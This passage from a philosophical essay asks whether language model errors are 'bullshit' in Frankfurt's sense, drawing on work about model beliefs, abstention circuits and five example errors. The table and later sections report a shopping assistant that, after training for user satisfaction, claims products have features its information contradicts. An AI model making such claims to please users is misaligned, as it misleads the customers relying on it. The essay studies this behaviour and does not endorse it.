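Landes rejects the idea that a model could care about giving the right answer: "There's nothing there to do the caring." *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a common view that sincere assertion requires a speaker to believe a claim and intend to communicate it. On this view, chatbots can't make sincere assertions if they have neither beliefs nor intentions. Some philosophers, including Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, think advanced models probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs, but Magnus and colleagues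 are less convinced.

If models have no attitudes, no experiment on a knowledge check could show that they care about truth. Critics could still call them indifferent in the weaker sense used for soft bullshit, but that label would apply equally to a model that always guessed and to one that never did. It would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone predict which model would invent a birthplace.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that when a chatbot uses the word "I", it is repeating the first-person language in its training data. Hearing someone say "I am angry" and repeating it doesn't give you a belief about yourself. Abstentions test this argument because "I don't know" is a statement about the speaker. Claude no doubt learned the wording of its apology about Batkin from human text, but whether it used this wording depended on features that indicated the name was unfamiliar, so it was doing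 more than repeating its training data. This is still far from self-awareness, since a fuel gauge's reading also depends on the state of the car it is part of.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein are more open to the possibility that models have minds. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation. An internal state should:

- carry information about the world;
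- affect what the system does;
- take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning;
- have a structure that mirrors what it represents;
- result from a suitable process of selection.

They argue that language models satisfy all five. As part of the evidence, they cite the study of Claude by Lindsey and colleagues.

Representation alone isn't belief, though. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that belief might also require a model to tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to decide what to write. This is very close to a truth check, and the evidence that models have one is weak. A model with only a knowledge check could hold back "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace without believing that answer was false.

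Whether models have desires and intentions depends partly on which theory of mind is right. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. On this view, the abstention circuit wouldn't be direct evidence about a model's mind, although the abstentions themselves could be. Goldstein and Levinstein think the main difficulty is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to identify a stable goal. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it.

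A model whose only stable goal was pleasing the user would fit Frankfurt's description well, because it would use the truth when that pleased people and ignore it otherwise. Abstentions are evidence that a model doesn't have this goal, since users often prefer an answer to "I don't know". Abstaining is easier to reconcile with a goal of pleasing the developer.

Representationalists, by contrast, think that having a belief or desire means having an internal state with the right causal role, so steering experiments are directly relevant for them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this view will make it easier to establish whether models have minds, since researchers have complete access to the models' internal states. Stability is still a problem, because a state that guides a model's answers under one prompt but not another may not count as a belief.

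The case that language models have goals is stronger for models that work as agents. A coding agent can divide a task into parts, test its work and change its plan when something fails. But users set its goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents start each session without memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have internal representations, but that the evidence on desires and intentions is inconclusive.

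### Five cases

The dependence argument gives different results for different errors, so it helps to apply it case by case. In the table, "indifferent" means that the model's claim didn't depend on any sign of whether the model had the knowledge or whether the claim was true.

| Case | What happened to the check | Does "indifferent" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, continuing text like a base model, guesses that Michael Batkin plays pickleball. | Absent, or not active enough to matter | Yes, though the model was not answering anyone's question. |
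| Claude names a paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write. | Failed, because a familiar name counted as knowledge | No, if this explanation of the error is right. |
| A model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. | The knowledge check had nothing to catch, and a truth check was absent or too weak. | Only if concern for truth requires checking the answer itself. |
| An assistant answers an unanswerable question despite a late push towards abstention. | Overridden | Partly. The warning had an effect, but other influences outweighed it. |
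| A shopping assistant claims that a product has a feature after training for user satisfaction. | Largely overridden when its information contradicts the claim or doesn't support it | Mostly, but its claims still depend somewhat on the facts. |

The guess about pickleball is the clearest case of indifference, but not the clearest case of bullshit. A base model continuing a document isn't telling anyone that the document is true, much as an actor isn't vouching for his lines. If a museum used the base model at its information desk, visitors would take its guesses as answers, and the case for calling them bullshit would be much stronger, even though nothing inside the model had changed.

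If Claude's signal wrongly indicated knowledge, the Karpathy error was a failure of competence. If Claude instead recalled the wrong title, the charge of indifference fits no better, because Claude did know something relevant. On Fisher's definition, however, the reply is still bullshit unless some process checked whether Karpathy wrote that particular paper.

How we judge the Obama case depends on how much a speaker must check to count as concerned for truth. People rarely check a memory that comes to mind easily, and we don't usually call them indifferent when it turns out to be wrong. But a person can often notice the mistake later or look up the answer when someone questions it. A model that had no way of detecting such an error would lack an ability that honest people normally have.

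*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* illustrates the problem with an unanswerable question that Qwen 3.5 4B should have declined. Late layers pushed towards abstention, but the final margin still favoured answering by 3.25. A small network given the contributions of the circuit's components correctly output a decision to abstain. The network made 12.2 percentage points more correct decisions than the models did, and a logistic regression on the same contributions made 10.6 points more, so most of the gain didn't require a complicated way of combining them.

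A warning can be outweighed and still be relevant, just as a person who tells a convenient lie may still have some regard for the truth. It matters what outweighed the warning. If the model had apparent evidence for its answer, it weighed the evidence wrongly, but if it had only a general tendency to answer, it was closer to the donor. Both explanations may be partly right, because the components that favour answering also contain much of the information about which questions are answerable.

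The shopping assistant comes closest to Frankfurt's bullshitter. *Machine Bullshit* treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense", which assumes an answer to the question Goldstein and Levinstein leave open. Even without this assumption, training clearly made the assistant's claims depend less on the facts. The researchers controlled the contents of the product list, so the dependence they measured is causal. Claims the assistant made without any information are good candidates for bullshit. If it had beliefs and intended to mislead the customer, the claims that contradicted the list look more like lies.

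### When the definition or the training changes

Other definitions of bullshit classify the five cases differently. If models have no minds, and having no attitudes is enough for indifference, all five are soft bullshit. Hard bullshit requires something like an intention to mislead, and the shopping assistant is the most plausible example. If bullshit is whatever fails to further an inquiry, Claude's wrong paper title counts as much as the shopping assistant's false claim, even though the first came from a failed check and the second from training that rewarded satisfaction.

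The answer also depends on the stage of training, so a single verdict on "language models" hides differences between them. A base model may have a recognition signal that never leads it to abstain. Further training can teach the model to use that signal to abstain, and later training for user satisfaction can make its claims depend less on what it has information about.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that this supports their view. If changing the reward can so easily make a model's claims depart from the facts, the model was only ever doing what its training rewarded, and the truth never mattered to it. This reply is serious, because we expect someone who cares about the truth to resist at least some pressure to ignore it. But honest salespeople can also become careless about the truth after years of earning commission. We would say they had stopped caring, which implies that they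 once cared.
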